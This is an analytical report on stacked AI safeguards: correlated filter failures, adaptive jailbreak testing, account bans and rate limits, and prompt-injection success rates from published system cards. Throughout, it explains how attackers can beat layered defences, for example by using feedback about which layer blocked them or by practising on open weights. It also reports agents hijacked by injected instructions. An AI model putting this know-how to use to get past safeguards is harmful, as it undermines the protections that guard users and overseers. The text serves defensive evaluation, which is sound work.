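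The extra cloud rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth when it was tested alone, but they did not improve any of the four stacks. On the cloud collection, all four judges had already caught every harmful action that the extra rules newly caught.

A new layer reduces the stack's miss rate by the current miss rate multiplied by the share of current misses that the new layer catches. The new layer's accuracy on all attempts is a good guide to that share only if it fails independently of the existing layers. Dung and Mai similarly argue that a less reliable safety technique can deserve more research effort than a more reliable one if its failures overlap less with those of other techniques.

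But independence alone isn't enough. A layer that ignored its input and blocked half of all actions at random would be independent of every judge, but it would only halve the miss rate and would also block half of the harmless actions. The pattern list has a milder version of this problem because it caught too little to matter much.

### Layers under attack

Yang's layers all judged the same fixed actions. An attacker can instead write a different prompt for each layer, and then it is less clear what it means for two layers to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things that a tester could measure:

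- **Shared weak goals:** whether the same goals are reachable past both layers when the attacker tailors an attack to each one.
- **Shared misses:** whether both layers fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula with φ describes.
- **The stack's breach rate:** how often an attacker succeeds against all the layers working together.

None of these can substitute for another. For example, an attacker might be able to get past each of two layers to reach the same goal, but only with prompts that the other layer would stop. Both layers would then be weak against that goal, but they would not miss any of the same prompts, so the stack might still stop the attacker.

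The two open models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, both from 2023. The automated attack made three runs at each of 100 goals against each layer separately. On Vicuna, the results for any two layers were correlated, with φ between 0.49 and 0.65, excluding one layer that blocked almost everything. These correlations look like strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then compared the correlations between layers with a baseline of 0.62, the average correlation between repeated attacks on the model without safeguards. The highest correlation for a pair of layers was only 0.03 above this baseline, and the baseline varied by more than that between pairs of runs. The layers did fail on the same goals, but no more than would be expected from attacking the unprotected model twice.

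Much of this agreement came from differences between goals, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Adjusting for how often attacks on each goal succeeded against the bare Vicuna model reduced the average φ between layers from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama-2, which resists more attacks, the same adjustment reduced it by only 34%. In Yang's similar analysis of the judges, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of their excess joint misses, depending on how it was measured. Shared difficulty seems to matter a good deal, but these results don't support a single figure for its effect.

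Alotaibi and Ahmed measured shared misses by putting the same 800 attack prompts to every layer. On Vicuna, two of the layers had a φ of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single prompt, not because they missed the same particular kinds of attack. The model gave its own answer in both cases, so the results were identical to each other and to the results with no layer at all. For this reason, the researchers recommend always including the bare model in such a comparison.

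A layer can also block many prompts with little benefit. On Llama-2, one probe that reads the model's internal activity blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Its results still correlated strongly with those of the bare model (φ = 0.965), because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the stack's breach rate by attacking all the layers together. They also tested a six-layer version without the guard model, a separate classifier trained to recognise harmful requests and answers, because there were too few breaches to compare with it in place. By itself, the guard model had let through only 3% of attacks on Vicuna, though it did worse against a second kind of attack.

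| Six-layer stack | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 74% | 15% |
| Best single layer | 65% | 5.3% |
| Predicted for the stack | 47% | 1.3% |
| Measured for the stack | 57% | 6.3% |

The prediction in the table is the share of attempts in which all six layers had failed when attacked separately. Unlike the product rule, it already allows for goals on which several layers are weak. It was still too low on both models. On Llama-2, the attacker breached the stack nearly five times as often as predicted, and the six layers together did no better than the best one alone.

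The product rule would have been even less accurate. Multiplying the six layers' separate breach rates on Vicuna gives about 14%, compared with the measured 57%. Each of those rates already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts the same refusals six times. A company would make the same mistake if it tested its complete system with one safeguard switched on at a time and then multiplied the results.

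Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers, but chance variation between runs of the attack could explain much of it. With a breach rate of 74% and a φ of 0.62, two runs against the undefended Vicuna model would both succeed on only about 67% of goals. Requiring two successes therefore lowers the figure by about 7 percentage points even with no layers to interact. The measured gaps for two-layer stacks were 7 to 9 points. A prediction for six layers requires the attack to succeed in six separate runs, whereas a real attacker needs to succeed only once against the whole stack. Under either explanation, the prediction underestimates the stack's breach rate.

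### False refusals in a stack

If layers refuse harmless requests independently at rates f₁, f₂ and so on, a stack refuses

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_k)

of them. Seven layers that each refuse 1% would together refuse 6.8%. Correlation helps here, because layers that refuse the same harmless requests cost users less than layers that refuse different ones. A layer chosen because it works differently from the others may therefore catch more attacks but also add more false refusals.

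On Vicuna, Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with the 60 predicted from separate tests. The formula for independent refusals gives 81%, but it counts the bare model's own refusals (8% of the prompts) seven times. Counting them once gives about 68%.

This gap can't be due to luck in an attack, because nobody was attacking and all three runs gave the same result. The stack refused 23 prompts that no single layer had refused. Two of the layers change what the model writes instead of just blocking text. One adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and the other submits altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. Together they evidently caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, the stack refused 398.

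A commercial product could not refuse this many requests, so its designers would have to loosen the layers or remove some. Loosening them would raise their miss rates. The fairest comparison therefore gives a stack and a single layer the same overall false-refusal rate, and at that rate a stack of mediocre layers might miss more attacks than one good layer.

### Applying the results to commercial stacks

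Both studies found that separate tests of each layer were a poor guide to how the whole stack performed. They also suggest caution about adding a simple, mechanical layer. Such a layer was the best addition in Yang's study, but the actions there were fixed, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts from one automated attack but none of the 100 from another, which produced ordinary-looking sentences. A low φ on fixed data shows that two layers make different mistakes on that data, but an attacker might still easily find a mistake they share.

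Neither study tested safeguards much like those on a current commercial chatbot. Yang used recent models, but as general-purpose judges of agents' actions and without an attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed included an attacker, but their models were small and three years old, and most of their layers did nothing against the main attack. A large company's classifiers, trained on many examples of attacks, might share fewer failures than Yang's judges because the company can train one on another's failures, or they might share more if the company trains them all on the same examples.

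Whether failure rates multiply also depends on how the layers are arranged. An attack gets past a cascade like the one Cunningham and colleagues built if either classifier misses it, so the miss rate is p₁ + p₂ minus the rate at which both miss. With two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks, that is 19% if they are independent and 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks. Correlation between the stages therefore lowers the cascade's miss rate. The product rule could apply only between the cascade as a whole and some other layer, such as the model's own refusals.

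### Layers and repeated attempts

A stack's joint miss rate can serve as the p in the formula for repeated attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt were an independent draw with the miss rates from Yang's two judges. At the 1.1% joint miss rate that the product rule predicts, an attacker would have a 67% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. At the measured 5.2%, the chance would be 99.5%. The attacker would need 63 attempts for an even chance of success at the predicted rate and 13 at the measured rate.

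Yang's data don't show that repeated attempts are independent. The 5.2% means that both judges missed 29 particular actions out of 560. If they always missed those 29 and always caught the rest, repeating every action 100 times would still get only 5.2% of them through. Real judges probably fall somewhere between that and full independence. When Yang had the Claude judges rate a sample of about 100 actions again, one at a time instead of in batches, each model made the same stop-or-allow decision as before in 88% to 94% of cases. Repeating an action would sometimes help an attacker, but much less often than if each decision were independent.

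The table shows how shared difficulty affects repeated attempts. It compares two pairs of layers, in which every layer misses 10% of attempts on average. The first pair is the imaginary one from earlier, except that ease of disguise now depends on the goal. Each layer in it misses 55% of attempts at the 10% of goals that are easy to disguise, and 5% of attempts at the rest. Each layer in the second pair misses 10% of attempts at every goal. In both cases, repeated attempts at the same goal are independent of each other.

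| Attempts per goal | Goals reached if some are easier to disguise | Goals reached if all are alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 1% |
| 10 | 12% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 30% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 93% | Almost 100% |

The stack with correlated failures is three times as likely to fail against a single attempt but only half as likely to fail against 100, because its failures are concentrated on a few goals. The attacker reaches those quickly, but the others take longer. This advantage over many attempts would help a defender little if the goals that are easy to disguise were also the most dangerous. An attacker willing to settle for any goal could also try only the easy ones, where each attempt would have a 30% chance of success.

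Resending the same text gives an attacker no new chance of passing a deterministic layer, such as Yang's rules or the input classifier in the earlier example of rewording. Suppose that rules which miss 13.4% of harmful actions stand in front of a judge that has an independent 10.5% chance of missing any action on each attempt. A first attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time, as the product rule predicts. After 100 attempts with the same text, nearly all of the actions that the rules miss have got through, while the rules have blocked the rest every time.

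If the attacker instead submitted a different, randomly chosen action each time, he would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. He could do better by finding one wording that the rules miss and reusing it, since each further attempt would then have a 10.5% chance of success instead of 1.4%.

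## When attempts are linked: attackers who learn and defences that lock them out

An attacker can learn from a failed attempt, and a defender can use the same failure to recognise the attacker. In both cases the attempts are no longer independent, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N no longer applies. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, and he learns enough from each failure to raise the chance by 0.01 percentage points. His hundredth attempt has a 1% chance of success, and he has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the 100 attempts. If he learned nothing, his chance of at least one success would be 1%.

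### How feedback turns a product into a sum

Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) lets people connect to a home router with an eight-digit PIN. The last digit is a checksum calculated from the other seven, so only 10,000,000 PINs are valid. An attacker who learned only whether a whole PIN was right might have to try all of them.

In 2011, Stefan Viehböck reported a flaw that made the search far shorter. The router's reply to a wrong PIN showed whether the first four digits were right. An attacker could therefore find those four digits in at most 10,000 attempts, then try the 1,000 possibilities for the rest. The total is at most 11,000 attempts, according to the CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011). The warning compares this with 100,000,000 PINs, but that figure includes PINs with invalid checksums.

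CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that freely available tools could recover a PIN in 4 to 10 hours. If that was the time for all 11,000 attempts, trying all 10,000,000 PINs at the same speed would have taken between five months and a year.

The numbers of possibilities for the two halves multiply if the attacker has to get both right at once, but they only add up if he can confirm each half separately. The same is true of a stack of filters. Suppose that three layers each let through 1% of attempts and fail independently. The attacker's average number of attempts then depends on what he can find out from a failure:

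| What the attacker learns from a failed attempt | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 1,000,000 |
| Whether it got past the first layer | About 10,100 |
| Which layer stopped it | About 300 |

The first row follows from the product rule. In the last row, the attacker spends about 100 attempts on each layer and combines the solutions. In general, an attacker needs about 1/(p₁p₂…p_k) attempts without feedback and about 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_k with feedback. A fourth layer of the same quality would raise the figure in the first row to 100,000,000 and the figure in the last row to only 400.

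These layers fail independently, so a test for correlated failure would not reveal a problem. Besides feedback, the figure of 300 depends on the attacker being able to keep his solution to one layer while he works on the next, and on the solutions still working when he combines them. With real filters, the solutions may interfere with each other. If only one set in ten worked, he would need about 3,000 attempts, still far fewer than a million.

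### Why fixed attack lists overstate security

The simplest way to test a filter is to replay a static attack set, a list of attacks prepared in advance. The results are easy to reproduce, but they only measure how well the filter resists an attacker who stops at the end of the list. The filter's designers may also have trained it on similar attacks.

An *adaptive attacker* uses the results of earlier attempts to adjust the next one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard pipeline that stopped a standard attack on every request in an especially dangerous set, but an attack designed for such pipelines succeeded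 on 71% of those requests.

A fixed list of attacks can also distort a comparison between an old model and a new one. Suppose each model fails on 10% of attacks, independently of the other. If a tester collects the attacks that worked on the old model and replays them on both models, the old one fails every time and the new one fails 10% of the time. The new model then looks ten times safer, even though both have the same overall failure rate.

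Attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tests. They were instructed to get past OpenAI's earlier models, so the company says that lower scores for those models are expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had not helped to produce Astra's training data. This helps to check whether Astra had learned to resist only the kinds of prompts one attacker writes, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models. OpenAI also ran adaptive tests with a range of limits on the number of attempts.

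Even an adaptive test can mislead if it uses only one kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of their layers with two automated methods, both of which adapted to the layer in front of them. On the Vicuna model, three of the results were:

| Defence | Success rate of first attack | Success rate of second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

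The guard model was by far the best layer against the first attack, while the instruction did nothing. Against the second attack, the instruction was the best layer and the guard model made little difference. A tester who had run only one of the attacks could easily have kept the wrong layer.

The second attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the first. Its smaller budget may explain why it did worse against most layers, but cannot explain why it did better against the guard model. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% intervals for the success rates against the guard model don't overlap: 1.6% to 5.6% for the first attack and 15.0% to 23.8% for the second. The two attacks succeeded on largely different runs. Of 300 runs against the guard model, 55 succeeded only with the second attack, 6 only with the first and 3 with both. Someone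 who used both attacks would have succeeded in 64 runs, or 21%.

A measured success rate is therefore closer to a minimum for what the best attacker could achieve than to an estimate of it. Its confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the attack the tester used, not for how well untried attacks might work.

### The race between a success and a ban

Defenders can learn from failures too. If a company closes an attacker's account after enough suspicious requests, the attacker has to succeed before that happens.

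Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. An attempt then has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability p, it fails and leads to a ban with probability (1 − p)d, or it fails without a ban and the attacker tries again. Attempts of the last kind only prolong the race, so the chance that the attacker succeeds before the ban is

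p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p is 0.1% and d is 1%, this is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999), or about 9%. Without bans, an attacker with unlimited patience would be certain to succeed eventually, but with them he gets an average of 91 attempts before he succeeds or loses the account. For small p and d, the result depends mostly on their ratio, so a company can reduce the attacker's chances about equally by making its filters ten times harder to pass or by detecting failed attempts ten times as often.

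But the attacker may have other accounts. If he has 20 and the company treats each one separately, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.909^20, or 85%.

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Success with one account | Success with 20 accounts | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | Almost 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 9% | 85% | 8 |
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 70 |

The company can do much better if it bans the person instead of the account. Suppose that each ban has a 50% chance of leading the company to all of the attacker's other accounts and shutting him out for good. If s is his chance of success with one account and ℓ is the chance that a ban shuts him out, then even an unlimited supply of accounts gives him a total chance of only

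s / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − ℓ)).

With s at 9% and ℓ at 50%, the attacker's chance of success is 17%. Even if only one ban in ten shut the attacker out, that chance would be 50% instead of nearly 100%. Linking accounts therefore helps considerably even if it often fails.

Delay weakens a ban. Suppose a failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the company, but a person then has to review the account before closing it. An attacker whose program sends 1,000 more requests during the review has a 67% chance of success with one account, instead of 9% with an immediate ban. If a *rate limit*, which caps the number of requests in a given time, held him to 50 more attempts during the review, his chance would be 14%.

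The formula also assumes that the attacker's chances stay the same, but an attacker who has learned to pass one layer keeps that knowledge when he loses an account. Bans therefore work much better when failures give him little information. In the three-layer example, an attacker who can solve the layers separately needs about 300 attempts, so with d at 1% he would expect to lose about three accounts. If he had to pass all three layers at once, he would need about 1,000,000 attempts and lose about 10,000 accounts.

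In practice, d also varies with the attacker's skill. Someone whose requests look harmless may be more likely to succeed and less likely to be noticed.

### What bans cost legitimate users

A harmless request can also look suspicious. Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged about 0.05% of live traffic in their trial. If each harmless exchange had a 0.05% chance of a false flag, a user would have a 39% chance of at least one in 1,000 exchanges. A company that closed accounts after a single flag would lose many of its most active customers.

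If the company waited for three flags, the same user would have only a 1.4% chance of a ban. An attacker whose failed attempts each had a 50% chance of being flagged would reach three flags after about six failures, only about four more than under a single-flag rule.

This works less well for people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1.5% of a chemist's questions, the rate for Anthropic's earlier classifiers on one chemistry exam set. After 200 questions, the chemist would have a 58% chance of at least three flags. Waiting for more flags does not help much when the same people keep getting false ones, so a company needs another way to recognise these people, such as human review.

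Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the number of bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4%, because some wrongly banned users presumably never appealed. It is unlikely to be as high as 11% unless most wrongly banned users didn't appeal, which these figures don't rule out.

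Anthropic reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 and, in its January 2026 edition, 1.45 million for the second half. It also broadened its description of the violations that can lead to a ban between those two editions, so the counts may not be fully comparable.

Anthropic's grounds for a ban include breaches of its terms of service and creating an account from an unsupported location, as well as repeated violations of its usage policy, so these figures are not counts of thwarted attackers. They also do not show how many banned people opened another account, or how many would have got past the filters without the ban, and therefore give no estimate of d.

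### Limits on failed logins

Login systems have explicitly limited failed attempts for much longer. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the American standards agency, normally require a system that has to limit guesses to disable a login method, such as a password, after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. The user must then link the method to the account again before using it.

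NIST chose a limit of 100 guesses as a compromise between the risk of a correct guess and the trouble of recovering a locked account. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. For a PIN that unlocks a login key on the user's own device, the limit is 10, which gives an attacker a 1 in 1,000 chance against a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance against a six-digit one. Real PINs are easier to guess because people favour certain numbers, so NIST also recommends blocking common choices such as 123456.

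After five consecutive failures of fingerprint or face recognition, or ten if the system has adequate protection against fakes, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with that protection, the system must disable the method.

A temporary lock slows an attacker down, while a permanent one can stop him. Technicolor, which made some of the routers with the WPS flaw, told the CERT Coordination Center that its products locked for five minutes after five failed attempts. It found that trying every PIN would take about 189 hours, including about 183 hours spent waiting out some 2,200 locks. An attack lasting eight days would be quite practical for a neighbour, though inconvenient for someone parked outside.

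Technicolor planned to replace this with a lock that would take effect after ten wrong PINs and last until the owner reset it. Ten attempts would give an attacker about a 1 in 180,000 chance of finding the PIN, even though the design flaw would still let him confirm the first half separately. Many other routers had no lock, and some stopped working under the attack until someone restarted them.

Login limits, like account bans, are much weaker against an attacker with many targets. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at six-digit codes on each of 10,000 accounts makes a million guesses without exceeding any account's limit, and has a 63% chance of getting into at least one account. Account limits also let a stranger lock out the owner by deliberately failing to log in, and NIST allows systems to take extra measures against this.

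An AI company cannot simply copy these rules, partly because a refused request may have been harmless, whereas a wrong PIN is always wrong. NIST also recommends resetting the count of failures after a successful login, which is reasonable because only someone with the secret should be able to log in. But anyone can get a chatbot to answer a harmless question, so if every normal answer reset the count of refusals, the limit would hardly restrain an attacker. The company has to look at the account's behaviour over a longer period.

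### Limits and repairs at AI companies

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems flag conversations and accounts, and trained staff then examine the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. If they ban a user, the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI gives no figures for how quickly it bans people or how often it finds their other accounts, which are the numbers needed to estimate d and ℓ.

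For Astra, OpenAI also uses a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. The company evaluated it on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. This tests whether the system recognises danger from scattered warning signs, but does not measure how well it stops someone who repeatedly tries to get past the filters.

A company can also respond to suspicion without closing the account, as OpenAI does when it makes Astra refuse more requests from users it rates as high risk. Suppose that p is 0.1% at first, that each failure has a 1% chance of making the company suspicious, and that p then falls to 0.01%. An attacker would have a 17% chance of success in 1,000 attempts, compared with 63% if p had stayed at 0.1%. In 10,000 attempts his chance would rise to 66%, because stricter refusals slow him down but still let him keep trying. They also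 harm a wrongly suspected user less than a ban does.

The best evidence on bans comes from tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company switched off account bans for these tests and gave the testers information that outsiders would not have. The testers looked for universal attacks, which work for many different harmful requests. Towards the end of several months of testing and fixes, finding such an attack set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI reports that UK AISI therefore thinks an ordinary attacker would probably be noticed and eventually banned.

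This is useful evidence that developing an attack can be much more conspicuous than using the finished attack. But it is a judgement about what would have happened, since the testers' accounts stayed open. OpenAI doesn't give the number of flags or the chance that each would have led to a ban. If there had been 100 flags, each with an independent 5% chance of a ban, an attacker using one account would have had less than a 1% chance of finishing. If each flag had a 0.5% chance of a ban, the attacker's chance of finishing would have been 61%.

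Another defence is to deprive the attacker of feedback. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, whichever layer caused them, and running every layer even after one has flagged a request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one did. Running every layer takes more computing, and legitimate users would learn less about why they were refused. In the three-layer example, perfect concealment would raise the average number of attempts needed to get through from 300 to 1,000,000. Nobody seems to have published the effect of uniform refusals on a commercial system.

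The nearest measurement comes from the same researchers' test pipeline. Their attack succeeded on 71% of requests when they could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. An attack they developed on a substitute pipeline and transferred to the target succeeded on 33%. The two attacks differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of hiding which layer blocked an attempt. Still, the 33% success rate shows that hiding this information would not by itself have made the pipeline safe.

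Companies can also repair weaknesses after someone finds them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with an attack on the AI model could have taken control of the computers the agent was using about 50% of the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. UK AISI's work on the biological safeguards led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the company responded to some by changing its products and to others by retraining its classifiers.

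If someone used an attack with a 50% success rate ten times a day, they would succeed about five times if the flaw were repaired after one day and about 150 times if it were repaired after a month. However, a real attacker would not report the flaw, so the time a company takes to notice an attack may matter much more than the repair time, which is all that OpenAI's one business day covers.

A repair also has to last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against Astra to check that they no longer worked, and used its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. Replaying old jailbreaks can show that a repair has held, but only the search for new ones can show whether a slightly different attack still succeeds. None of these accounts gives the attack success rate before and after a particular repair.

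### Where limits cannot apply

These limits work only if the company runs the system itself. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without an account, a rate limit or a monitor. In the formula for the race, d is then zero, so a persistent attacker is certain to succeed eventually if p is above zero. The attacker can also remove the classifiers around the model, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

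Open weights can weaken the defences of closed systems too, because attackers can practise on them unobserved. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise companies not to release their safeguard models or closely related models. Their transferred attack needed at most 40 attempts per request on the target pipeline. If each failed attempt on that pipeline had carried a 1% chance of a ban, an attacker would have had at least a 67% chance of completing a given request without being banned.

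Account bans are also a poor defence against prompt injection. The attacker may have no account with the AI company, so a ban would fall on the user whose agent read the attacker's web page or email. The company can still block the page or sender if it can identify them, but a new web address or email account may be easier to get than a new account with the company.

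## Published results for AI systems at one attempt and at many

Most published figures on repeated attempts concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system cards.

Each scenario in Anthropic's tests is a simulated task with one goal for the attacker. The agent may be writing software, browsing the web, or operating a computer through what appears on its screen (screen control). In the coding and screen-control tests, the attacker is usually Shade, an automated system from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade makes 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser tests have 10 attempts per scenario.

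The table gives results from four cards published between February and September 2026. In every row, the model wrote out its reasoning before acting ("thinking"). The safeguards are mostly detectors that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads.

| Model and setting | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
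|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 9.7% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.8, screen control | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| Opus 5, screen control | 0.54% | 0.25% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |
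| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 2.05% | 77.5% | 45.0% |
| Fable 5.1, screen control | 0.07% | 0.07% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |

The safest setting varies by model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in coding, but attacks succeeded against it in most screen-control scenarios, while Fable 5.1 resisted attacks far better in screen control than in coding. Some of this variation is due to the attackers, which differed between settings and from one system card to the next.

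The cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 label the per-attempt figures as the success rate at one attempt, but the figures seem to be averages over all the attempts. Anthropic's later Opus 5 card repeats the 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and defines it as the share of all attempts that succeeded. The 17.8% for the screen-control test can't come from one attempt at each of its 14 scenarios, because that would give a multiple of about 7.1%. If Shade improves during its 200 attempts, the average overstates its chance of success on the first.

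### How the curves differ from independent attempts

The next table compares the reported results with those expected if every attempt at every scenario had the same independent chance of success. The last two rows come from a fixed set of attacks.

| Test, without safeguards | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Expected if all attempts were alike | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
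| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, screen control | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed set | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, fixed set | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

If every attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be expected to breach 79% of scenarios within eight attempts. Shade breached 11 of the 14 scenarios with Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts and failed to breach the other three. Under the same assumption, the chance that a given scenario would remain unbreached after 200 attempts is about 1 in 10^17, so the scenarios must differ in difficulty, the attempts within a scenario must be linked, or both.

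The Opus 5 screen-control result shows how much success rates can differ between scenarios. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts means about 15 successes, all in one scenario. About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario succeeded and none succeeded in the other 13, so the 0.54% average does not match the rate in any scenario.

On the fixed set, the reported 2.0% for Opus 5 is close to the 3.0% expected if every attempt had the same chance of success, but this doesn't show that the scenarios were equally hard to breach. If 27 of the 28 scenarios were impossible to breach and attempts at the other succeeded 5.6% of the time, the average single-attempt success rate would still be 0.2%, and 15 attempts per scenario would breach 2.1% of the scenarios on average. Fifteen attempts per scenario are too few to tell these cases apart when successes are this rare.

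Such small differences between models can also be misleading. In the September card, Anthropic counts two successful screen-control attempts against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 has the lower rate per attempt. But the two successes against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios, while all five against Opus 5 were in one, so Opus 5 did better by number of scenarios breached. Neither difference is large enough to show which model is safer.

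The same card corrects an error in the Opus 5 card, which had reported that attacks breached 13 of 40 coding scenarios with thinking and 8 of 40 without it. Gray Swan later found that the runs labelled as without thinking had also used it. The two sets of runs may have used different thinking settings, but much of the difference between 13 and 8 may be chance, which gives a rough idea of how much such results vary.

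### What the safeguards changed

In Anthropic's screen-control test of Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt by nearly half, but the number of scenarios breached within 200 attempts fell only from 11 to 8. In coding with Opus 4.8, safeguards cut successful attempts by 70% and breached scenarios by 35%.

Safeguards often make each attempt less likely to succeed, but not by enough to make a success in 200 attempts unlikely. If they reduce the chance per attempt in a scenario from 10% to 3%, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts falls only from almost 100% to 99.8%. To give a 50% chance that all 200 attempts fail, they would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.35%.

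In coding tests against Opus 5, a stronger version of Shade succeeded on 90.93% of attempts without safeguards and 18.21% with them, but it breached all 40 scenarios either way. Even with safeguards, it succeeded an average of 36 times per scenario, so they would have given little protection against an attacker who needed only one success.

Improving the model itself can also lower the success rate of single attempts without lowering the rate over many attempts. In the screen-control test with thinking and no safeguards, 28.0% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 17.8% against Opus 4.6. Within 200 attempts, the attacker breached 78.6% of scenarios with either model.

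Anthropic found no statistically significant change in the success of repeated attacks on Opus 4.8 in screen control when safeguards were added. The number of breached scenarios rose from seven to eight out of 14, which Anthropic attributes to one scenario going from no successes in 200 attempts to one. The test could miss a substantial benefit or harm, because seven breaches in 14 scenarios gives a 95% interval of 23% to 77% for the breach rate.

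Safeguards did much better in the browser tests. For Opus 4.8, they reduced the number of breached scenarios from 81 of 129 to 5. But the attacker had only ten attempts at each scenario. If attempts were independent and succeeded 0.5% of the time on average, the share of scenarios breached in 200 attempts could be anything up to 63%.

For the Opus 5 browser test, Anthropic used a stronger set of safeguards called auto mode, which combines the detectors with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, but only 11 had been breached without safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how often auto mode would stop an attack that gets past the model. Although auto mode stopped the attacks in all 11, it could still miss up to 24% of such scenarios. The Opus 4.8 result is better evidence because auto mode reduced the number of breached scenarios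 from 81 to 1.

Anthropic says an attack must defeat the detectors and the action classifier independently, because the detectors check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. Acting at different points may well make their failures less correlated, but it doesn't guarantee independence.

Some safeguards also let more attacks through in return for fewer false alarms. In the browser tests of Opus 4.6 without thinking, an older set of safeguards allowed a breach in 1 of 389 scenarios and a newer set in 3. The newer set raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic. The company adopted the newer set, which seems reasonable, particularly as the difference between one breach and three could easily be due to chance.

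### A classifier that exposed an older model

Fable 5.1's poor result in coding comes from requests that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Anthropic's classifiers can pass a request to Opus 4.8 when they suspect it involves cyberattacks. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid answer. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

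The classifier is meant to stop users from misusing the stronger model, but here it also replaced that model with one that was easier for a third party to hijack. These substitutions probably also explain why the number of coding scenarios breached with Opus 5 rose from 13 in its own card to 27 in the September card, the first to include them. In the later test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the Opus 5 requests.

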